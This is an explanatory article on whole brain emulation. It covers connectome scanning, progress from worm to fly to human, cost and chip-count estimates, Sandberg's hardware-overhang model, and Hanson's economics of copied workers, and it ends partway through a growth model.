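# Risks from whole brain emulation and from a population of digital successors

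## What a brain emulation is and how close anyone is to making one

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for turning a particular brain into a computer program. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes the basic idea as scanning a brain in fine detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The term also refers to the research field. A single running program of this kind, treated as an individual, is called an emulation, though some writers say "upload" or "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, a mouse brain or even a worm's complete nervous system.

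Researchers who study large-scale risks took up the subject because anyone holding such a file could duplicate the person in it. The economist Robin Hanson began writing about the consequences in 1994, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged the possible economic and social impact large enough to deserve study even if its probability was low. Later writers have asked whether a population of these programs could outgrow or replace biological humans, and whether this could happen too fast for anyone to guide it. The answers depend partly on what the technology must copy, how much that costs and how far the work has progressed.

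A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so if the model were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

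Emulation differs from most AI in the same way. Engineers who train an AI system choose an architecture and let an algorithm adjust its internal numbers until the outputs fit the data. In an emulation, the architecture and as many of the numbers as possible come from measurements of brain tissue. Neuromorphic AI lies between the two, because its designers borrow principles from the brain, such as units that fire in pulses, but don't copy a particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation research to yield neuromorphic by-products, which is why people argue over whether the research would speed up the arrival of advanced AI.

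They hypothesize that researchers could emulate a brain without knowing how its parts add up to intelligence or consciousness. Researchers would need a database of the parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If this is right, people could build a working mind without understanding it.

### Scan, translate, run

Scanning starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. This destroys the brain, as do all the methods that now come closest to the detail an emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would be much harder to scan a living brain without destroying it than to use this "slice-and-dice" approach. A newer method, expansion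 microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells it up to twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which barely show up under an electron microscope.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software aligns them and traces each neuron through them, and human proofreaders correct the places where it has split one cell into pieces or merged two cells into one. The result is a connectome, the complete map of a brain's neurons and their connections. It gives the number of contacts between two cells but not the strength or delay of the signals that cross them. To build a model, researchers have to estimate those quantities from the tissue's chemistry, from recordings of living brains, or by guesswork.

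To run the model, a computer updates every neuron in small steps of time, usually with a simulated body and surroundings attached. The commonest neuron model in current work is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which in its simplest form obeys

τ · dVᵢ/dt = (V₀ − Vᵢ) + g · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, which leaks back towards a resting value V₀ at a rate set by τ. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory. sⱼ(t) marks the moments when neuron j fires, and g is a constant that converts synapse counts into signal strength. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, neuron i fires and its voltage resets. Real neurons are far more complicated, with branching shapes and dozens of kinds of ion channel. How much of that detail an emulation can leave out is a long-standing open question.

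### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where neuroscientists, microscopists and computing experts discussed what emulation would take and left ethics and economics aside. The roadmap sorts possible models into eleven levels of detail, from level 1, classic AI that models no neurons, to level 11, which tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Emulation is feasible only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that at some level the larger processes run independently of the fine detail beneath them. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce a program's logic without modelling the currents in the chip. Nobody has shown that brains have it or, if they do, at which level.

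In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the required detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The roadmap's estimates for a human brain running in real time were as follows.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year for $1 million of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
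| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of the cell | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | 2044 to 2087 |

The processing estimates are found by multiplication. At level 5, for instance, 10^15 cell compartments times 10^3 operations per update times 10^4 updates per second gives 10^22 operations per second. The two years in each row are extrapolated from the price of processing power on supercomputers and on ordinary machines. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

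The range spans seven orders of magnitude mostly because researchers don't know what level of detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details are necessary as unresolved. A model that Sandberg built in 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, to estimate when emulation might arrive, draws the level at random around the workshop's consensus. The roadmap's judgement that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold the field back now looks mistaken, because later surveys of the work point to a different obstacle.

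### From worm to human

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Critics of emulation often ask why there is still no working emulation of it four decades later. A large part of the reason is that the wiring doesn't supply most of the numbers a model needs. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons for minutes at a time, and the cells are hard to track because the worm's body twists. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and others stimulated neurons with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often travelled in ways that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 neurons in a simulated body and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical.

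Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and transparent brains, so researchers can film much of the brain at work. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, describes a collaboration between Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google that recorded 70,000 neurons in a single larva during behavioural tasks and then scanned its brain. Datasets that combine activity and wiring from one individual are the best material for emulation and are exceptionally rare. This one has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was still under way when Schons wrote.

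Emulation is furthest along for the adult fruit fly. Proofreaders put 33 person-years into the first version of its complete brain map, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). A newer map of a male fly includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body and has about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the earlier map into a very simple running model, in which every neuron had identical properties and every connection's strength was its synapse count times one constant, which the team set by trial and error. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the feeding circuits and matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about a fly's reflexes. It is weaker evidence about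 mammals, because fly brains vary little between individuals and learning shapes the mammalian cortex far more.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Models of the mouse brain cover only single regions. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its some 16,000 cells. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. This did not emulate any person's brain, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

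### Costs, and why data is the bottleneck

Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. For rodents, whose neurons are larger and more branched, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that the full cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human to bring the cost of a whole connectome to a billion dollars.

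The mouse target looks reachable. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Since then Google Research has released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80, and the nonprofit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour signature. Schons now thinks these advances, combined with expansion microscopy, could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. A first human connectome, scaled up from the mouse at present equipment prices, would cost about $100 billion.

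Hardware is a lesser obstacle. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors and around 10^19 operations per second. That rate is ten times the roadmap's figure for level 4 but within reach of a large data centre. Moving data between the processors slows such models down more than the arithmetic does. For small brains, computing power has not been the constraint for decades, because a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times the worm's total. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the short summary of the 2025 project, identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier.

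The shortage is worst for recordings of living brains. Researchers can now record about a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million data points per second. Capturing every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion data points per second in a mouse and 17 trillion in a human. Researchers can scan dead tissue for as long as funding lasts, but to record a living brain they have to get light or electrodes into it without seriously damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning, in flies and fish, how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then applying those predictions to scans of larger brains. Human emulation depends on this approach, which no one has yet shown to work.

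### The fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose stated interest is uploading, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company said it had connected a complete fruit fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The technical details in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) support a more modest claim.

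The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon. It has about 140,000 identical integrate-and-fire neurons and some 50 million connections. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes the response. The software then reads a handful of neurons that carry commands to the body, and the body moves, which changes what the fly senses next. Two pairs of neurons steer, another sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming and feeding.

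A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons. Eon used only a few, and its staff chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. These neurons adjust separate controllers that move the legs, which their makers had trained to imitate the gait of real flies. The visual system is connected but hardly influences behaviour, and the company calls it "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Eon says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

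Other neuroscientists made the criticism more forcefully. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, within two weeks Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington had connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly body and trained the link between them until the hybrid walked. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's legs, then a walking fly is no evidence that the wiring inside is right. The criticism applies only partly to Eon's demonstration, since Eon says it set the link between brain and body by hand, whereas Brunton's group trained theirs. But it does rule out the walking as evidence, because the walking came from trained controllers. The remaining evidence is that sugar and dust triggered the appropriate commands, which the 2024 model had already shown without a body. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the system is "not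 a full blown copy of a fly".

After the male fly map was released in the autumn, a wave of amateur projects appeared to show fly brains playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model had been fitted to a single track and made little use of its visual input.

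### Why a model with fixed connections cannot learn

Plasticity is the set of rules by which connections between neurons change with experience, and current brain models mostly leave it out. In the equation given earlier, the voltages Vᵢ change from moment to moment, but the connections Aᵢⱼ stay fixed. After an input ends, the voltages leak away within a fraction of a second, and the network returns to its previous state. Neurons connected in loops can keep one another active and so hold a trace of the input somewhat longer. Once that activity dies down, the model keeps no record of the input and will respond to it the same way the next time. To learn, the model would need a second equation for how Aᵢⱼ changes with activity.

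Brains have many such rules. Some strengthen or weaken a synapse for seconds, others change it for hours or years, and over days whole connections grow or disappear. A scan cannot reveal these rules directly because it is a single snapshot of a dead brain. It may preserve what a person had learned, in the sizes and positions of the synapses, but it does not show how the synapses would have changed next. Observing the rules at work would require tracking individual synapses in a living brain for days, and recordings in every species cover at most a hundredth of a lifetime.

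An emulation made from an excellent scan but without plasticity might, at best, recognise old friends and answer questions about its childhood, and then forget each conversation soon after it ended. It could not learn a new job or carry a research project from one week to the next. Nearly every scenario in which emulations transform the economy or speed up science assumes that they can do both. No existing model has all the components that Schons considers necessary for a viable emulation, which are plasticity, the wiring, accurate neural activity, certain non-neuronal cells and chemical signalling such as hormones.

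### Forecasts

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These figures are optimistic, and Schons would not be surprised if the costs were ten times as high, or if the mouse took ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The human budget also depends on scanning becoming much cheaper, because the connectome alone would cost $100 billion at present prices. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, also estimated three to eight years for small animals and put human emulation a few decades away. The two estimates are not independent, since one of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025 report.

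The late-2040s date is for the first human models, which Schons expects to be generic because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals to cover a whole brain. Such a model would think like a human but would not reproduce any particular person, and it would lack the memories and skills of a trained adult. Sandberg and Bostrom treat emulating an individual as a separate, higher standard of success, and most arguments about copied workers are about emulations of this kind. No one has offered a well-supported date for emulating an individual.

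Forecasts for human-level AI are mostly earlier than those for emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, the same year as Schons's optimistic date for emulation. But that median was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, and almost all the uncertainty about emulation is about how much later it might come.

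One reason to expect AI before brain emulation is that AI developers only need a system that performs well, however it works, and can draw on a vast stock of existing text and images. Emulation researchers must get their data from tissue, through a long series of steps in which one failure can spoil the rest. Schons doubts that AI will speed this up as much as people hope, because much of the speed depends on chemistry and living animals. Emulation is also a far smaller field than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

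*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the broadest collection of expert opinion on digital minds in general. It reports a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people, who were 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 specialists in AI research and policy; 7 professional forecasters; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. This includes other kinds of conscious AI as well as conscious emulations, so the answers are not forecasts of emulation specifically.

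The median respondent thought digital minds 90% likely to be possible in principle and 73% likely to ever be created. The median estimates for their creation were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents rated brain simulations as the type most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be machine learning systems. Most (89%) thought it unlikely that any digital mind would be created before AGI. Caviola and Saad warn that this figure may reflect confidence that AGI is near more than a belief that digital minds must come after it.

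Respondents answered many of the remaining questions on the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Respondents expected companies to make most of them, chiefly in the United States and China, and expected the public to underestimate how much they could suffer or flourish. Most thought that a sizable number of digital minds would claim to have experiences or to deserve legal protection. Respondents disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good on balance, but leaned slightly towards yes. They also slightly favoured a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040.

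Caviola and Saad recruited largely through networks of people who already study these topics, and they say their sample probably over-represents those who find digital minds plausible or important. A larger and more representative survey that they cite, by Dreksler, Caviola and others, still produced the same date, 2050, for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. The forecast of a billion humans' worth of welfare within five years has no such cross-check, and the assumption behind it makes it a poor guide to how fast emulations would multiply.

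### What a working emulation would make possible

Arguments about risk assume a working emulation and reason from what its owner could do with it. The owner could copy it, turning one trained mind into a thousand for the price of the hardware, without raising and educating a thousand people. Its speed would depend on the machine. The Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than real time, but a good enough computer could run an emulation faster than real time, up to limits set by how quickly processors exchange signals. The owner could save its state and restore it later to undo a day's experience, or to start every morning with the same rested worker. The owner could also edit it by changing stored numbers, without surgery, though someone who had built the emulation without understanding it would have trouble predicting the effect of a change. And the owner could delete it in an instant, which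 might amount to killing someone, depending in part on whether emulations are conscious.

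## How suddenly large numbers of emulations could appear

A working emulation needs a scan of a brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model, and a computer powerful enough to run it. How many emulations appear at first depends on which of these comes last. If the computer comes last, the first emulation will take up most of the largest machine its makers can afford. It may run slower than a living person, and running a second one will require more hardware. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will have improved in the meantime. Whoever supplies the missing piece could then run thousands of copies at once, or a smaller number at high speed. Computing power already in place when the last piece arrives is called a hardware overhang.

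An overhang leaves little time to learn what the first emulations are like before there are a great many. Shulman (2012) wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that abundant computation would allow an extremely rapid population explosion, so it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the human population.

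### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

The idea grew out of a dispute about AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that cheap hardware would soon match the brain and that human-level AI software would follow within about two decades. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, describes the link between hardware and machine intelligence as fairly weak. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but what machines could do had not improved nearly as much. Progress may have depended on rare insights that have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

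Shulman and Sandberg argued that a late but smooth transition to human-level AI is hard to defend. If the software is easy to develop, human-level AI should arrive early, on machines barely able to run it, and growth after that would keep pace with new hardware. If the software is hard, human-level AI should arrive late, on machines far more powerful than it needs, and a very abrupt change would follow. Sandberg added that emulation carries the same risk of abrupt change if neuroscience holds the field back.

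The argument assumes that hardware keeps improving until emulation arrives. If chips stopped getting cheaper soon after they could run one emulation, a late arrival could be as gradual as an early one.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to quantify the bottlenecks. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result.

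1. Draw the level of biological detail an emulation needs from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, roughly level 5 on the 2008 roadmap's scale, with a spread of one level. This gives the required computing power, C.
2. Draw a hardware budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future for computing prices by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. This gives M(t), the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. Hardware is ready once M(t) · B reaches C.
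4. Draw a start date for large-scale scanning research within the next 30 years. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, with a standard deviation of ten years.
5. Draw the date when neuroscientists can interpret the scans, counting from the same start date but with a standard deviation of 30 years, because this is the hardest step to predict.

Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Sandberg ran 100,000 simulations of when this might happen. In 20% of runs, computers never became powerful enough. Among the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, with a quarter before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

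Sandberg called the model in many ways just a combination of his own guesses, and his appendices show how much it depends on the price data. With an older dataset, the median moved only to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51%, and hardware fell to 32%. With a plain exponential curve instead of an S-curve, the median moved to 2115 and hardware was generally the last to arrive. The model therefore gives little reason to think one bottleneck is more likely than another.

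How suddenly emulations appear depends on whether hardware, neuroscience or scanning is the last technology to mature. If hardware comes last, people will have plenty of warning, because they will see working emulations of small animals long before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may follow a long period without visible progress, when most people have stopped paying attention. If scanning comes last, a few scanned brains may be copied to create a large population.

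### What a million dollars buys on arrival

Sandberg measured the overhang by what he called the overshoot, the number of real-time emulations that a million dollars of computing can run in the year of arrival, T:

O = 10⁶ · M(T) / C

He chose a million dollars because that is roughly the price at which an emulation begins to compete with a human worker. When hardware comes last, the project's whole budget buys exactly one emulation, so M(T) · B = C and the formula reduces to O = 10⁶ / B. With budgets between $1 million and $1 billion, the overshoot must lie between 0.001 and 1. When something else comes last, computing has been getting cheaper since the year the hardware was ready, Tₕ. If a dollar buys a fraction g more computing each year, then

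O = (10⁶ / B) · (1 + g)^(T − Tₕ)

Suppose B is $100 million and g is 30%, the historical rate for AI chips according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The waiting times below are only illustrations.

| Last piece to arrive | Wait after hardware is ready | Overshoot | Hardware cost of one emulation | Emulations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | 0.01 | $100 million | 1 |
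| Scanning | 10 years | 0.14 | $7 million | 14 |
| Neuroscience | 30 years | 26 | $38,000 | 2,600 |

Some of Sandberg's runs produced far larger numbers. The densest cluster had overshoots below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16. He was unsure how plausible these cases were, and part of the tail is physically absurd. In the top 5% of his price curves, a dollar in 2100 buys more than 3 × 10^52 operations per second. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores each bit in a single atom, so a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such a computer.

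The model also includes only processing power, because Sandberg expected memory to be sufficient many years earlier, an expectation that now looks wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. They compare two leading supercomputers, Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in the United States today, and find a 42,400-fold increase in processing power but only a 540-fold increase in memory. If memory limits the number of emulations, a forecast based on processing power alone would have overstated the growth in that number over those two decades by a factor of about 80.

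### The case for arriving early

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) examined whether the order of research would affect the risk. It concluded that if a hardware overhang is the danger, emulation is safer before one has built up, and argued that slower processors would make the technology's impact more gradual. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought much would depend on how well people could secure the computers that run emulations.

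They also suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, though they considered this suggestion weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Scans could accumulate while the neuroscience caught up, and many different people could then be emulated at about the same time, which would increase the initial population of emulations. The advantage would presumably be variety, since a population started from many people is less likely to consist of copies of one person.

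The two suggestions are in tension. Under the first argument, scanning brains before understanding them is safe only if sufficient computing power is still the last requirement to be met. Otherwise, the hardware overhang grows during the wait for neuroscience.

### How many emulations the world's chips could run

Recent hardware figures let us check how large the overhang already is. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a moderately complex model of a human brain in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and each synapse strengthens or weakens briefly with use. The model leaves out long-term learning. According to a 2026 estimate that adds it, running one emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. The H100 is an Nvidia AI processor that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

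Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and storing the changing state of each takes about 20 bytes, or about 3.5 petabytes in total. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need roughly 40,000 of them. The lower figure of 10,000 assumes that programmers could reduce the total to about one petabyte by deleting the weakest synapses, which no one has tried on a detailed brain model.

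The arithmetic would need only about 5,000 chips if the program is event-driven, meaning it updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Most simulations update every synapse 10,000 times per simulated second, but a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times in that second, so nearly all of those updates change nothing important.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation. If every other use of AI stopped, those 16 million could run 400 to 1,600 emulations, depending on how many chips each one needs. OpenAI's share, about 1.7 million, could have run 40 to 170. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected similar growth that year, which would raise the total to 1,200 to 4,800 emulations by the end of 2026.

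At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the processors for one emulation would cost between $250 million and $1 billion. That is an overshoot of 0.001 to 0.004, at the bottom of the range Sandberg calculated for cases where hardware is the last technology to arrive. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour each would cost $20,000 to $80,000 for each hour the emulation ran.

These totals are also rough because they ignore differences in memory, as Epoch AI cautions. Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that it converts other chips into H100s by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A chip with the speed of an H100 and twice the memory would count as one H100 but could hold twice as much of an emulated brain.

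### Why the speed limit is about five times human speed

A detailed brain model advances in steps of about 100 microseconds of simulated time. Because each step depends on the one before, all the chips must finish a step and exchange their signals before any can begin the next. To run the model at N times human speed, they must do this within about 100/N microseconds.

If an emulation is spread over 20,000 chips, near the middle of the estimate, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step must take no more than 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for processing synapses and passing signals between chips. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons, so the practical ceiling is around five times human speed.

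The owner could speed up an emulation by spreading the same brain over more chips, but each emulation would then cost more and the world could run fewer of them. This would stop working long before 100 times human speed, because at that speed each step would last one microsecond, about as long as one round trip across the network.

Even a ceiling of five times human speed is optimistic. The Fudan University simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so an emulation at that ceiling would run 600 times faster than the closest thing anyone has built.

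### Assumptions that would change the figures

The amount of biological detail matters most. The 2026 estimate assumes five compartments per neuron, or about 4 × 10^11 in the whole brain. For level 5, the 2008 roadmap assumed 10^15 compartments and 10^22 operations per second. An H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second on this kind of work, so one emulation at that level would need about 77 million H100s, several times the number operating at the end of 2025.

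The requirement could also be much lower. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes its benchmark for a human brain, 10^15 operations per second, from a 2020 survey of estimates by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. One H100 can reach that speed on the matrix arithmetic used in AI, and about eight could reach it on less regular calculations. But Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way, which doesn't require reproducing a particular person. To run an emulation on so little hardware, someone would have to compress it into a program that needs much less computation without losing the person, and it is unclear whether that can be done.

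Even the number of synapses is uncertain. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) gives 10^15 for the human brain, about six times the figure used in the chip estimate. The table shows how each change affects the number of emulations that 16 million chips could run.

| Assumption | Chips per emulation | Emulations on 16 million chips |
|---|---|---|
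| 2026 estimate | 10,000 to 40,000 | 400 to 1,600 |
| 10^15 synapses | 60,000 to 240,000 | 70 to 270 |
| Roadmap's level 5 | About 77 million | None in real time |
| 10^15 operations per second is enough | 1 to 8 | 2 million to 16 million |

The speed limit is just as sensitive to how the neurons are modeled. With 100 compartments per neuron, updating the neurons would take about 230 microseconds per step on the same 20,000 chips, and the emulation would run at less than half human speed. If a simpler model stayed accurate with steps of one millisecond, the limit would rise about tenfold.

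Different hardware could make emulations much faster. Researchers have run a fly's connectome on Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip whose circuits imitate neurons, and they report that most such systems do not slow down on complicated wiring as graphics processors do. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Hala Point, has about 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, so matching the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take more than 1,300 of them. Estimates of far greater speeds rely on purpose-built circuits. If such a circuit could compute one firing of a neuron in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits, an emulation could run about a million times faster than a brain, provided its owner could afford the energy and cooling. Nobody has designed such a circuit for a realistic neuron.

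### Whether earlier would be safer

If the 2026 chip estimate is about right, emulations created today would be few and expensive, and none would think much faster than a person, which is roughly what Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for. But Schons's optimistic estimate for even a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, and hardware will improve before then.

Running a million emulations would take 10 to 40 billion H100-equivalents, or 625 to 2,500 times the stock operating at the end of 2025. If that stock kept tripling every year, it would be large enough in six or seven years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last without a transformation of the economy, since spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even if the stock only doubled every two years, it would reach the required size between about 2044 and 2048. The AI industry could therefore have enough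 hardware for a million emulations by the time the first one is ready, whatever emulation researchers do.

On that slower path, bringing emulation forward by ten years would cut the number that could run on arrival by a factor of 32. This benefit depends on speeding up the neuroscience, the part of the work that money and computing power have accelerated least. Arriving earlier would also leave ten fewer years to prepare, and Sandberg himself wrote that adapting to emulation might take decades of early effort. A hardware-limited arrival might not feel gradual, because the number of emulations could triple every year if the stock of chips were still tripling every year.

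The argument for scanning first is weaker. Scanning may well advance faster than understanding even without a policy to encourage it, because living brains are so hard to record. But a first human scan would cost about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes. An optimised form of expansion microscopy might reduce that to about $4 billion, though nobody has yet built one with both the speed and the resolution required. Even at the lower price, a large number of people are unlikely to have been scanned before the neuroscience catches up. Emulation could then begin with a very large number of computers and only a handful of people to copy.

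## What cheap copying would do to growth, wages and human livelihoods

Hanson argues that copying trained workers for the price of a computer would end the long rise in wages and make the economy grow faster than it ever has. He first made the case in "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, then modeled it mathematically, and later wrote a book on the resulting society, *The Age of Em* (2016).

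### Copying until the wage meets the cost of a computer

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether there should be more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start without her job, spouse or possessions, so she agrees only if it could earn enough to make its life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. She keeps agreeing to new copies until competition among them brings the wage down to her minimum.

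Most emulations might refuse to be copied for low-paid work, but wages would still fall if a few were willing, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Lawyers who held out for higher pay would lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and many of those still working would be copies of the same person. Copies could borrow to pay for training in trades that no emulation had learned.

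In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the wage for a job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the cost of training one emulation, plus whatever extra it takes to get a second capable emulation to compete. If a million copies share $1 million of training, it adds one dollar to the cost of each. The wage would then be close to a subsistence wage, which just covers hardware and energy. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of this cost once a thousand people had been scanned to compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds were available.

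### The growth model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he first circulated in 1998, adds machine workers to a textbook model of growth. Output per year is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ, where L = H + U

A is the general level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as factories, and M is ordinary computers. L is labour, the sum of human workers H and machine workers U, who may be emulations or AI systems. The exponents set how strongly output depends on each input. People can consume the output or use it to build more capital and computers:

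Y = C + K′ + P · (M′ + U′)

C is consumption, a prime marks the rate at which a quantity increases, and P is the price of the computer that a machine worker runs on. Investors will pay for a machine worker only if its wages cover the interest on that price and the value the computer loses as newer ones get cheaper. Competition among investors then sets the wage at

w = P · (i + d)

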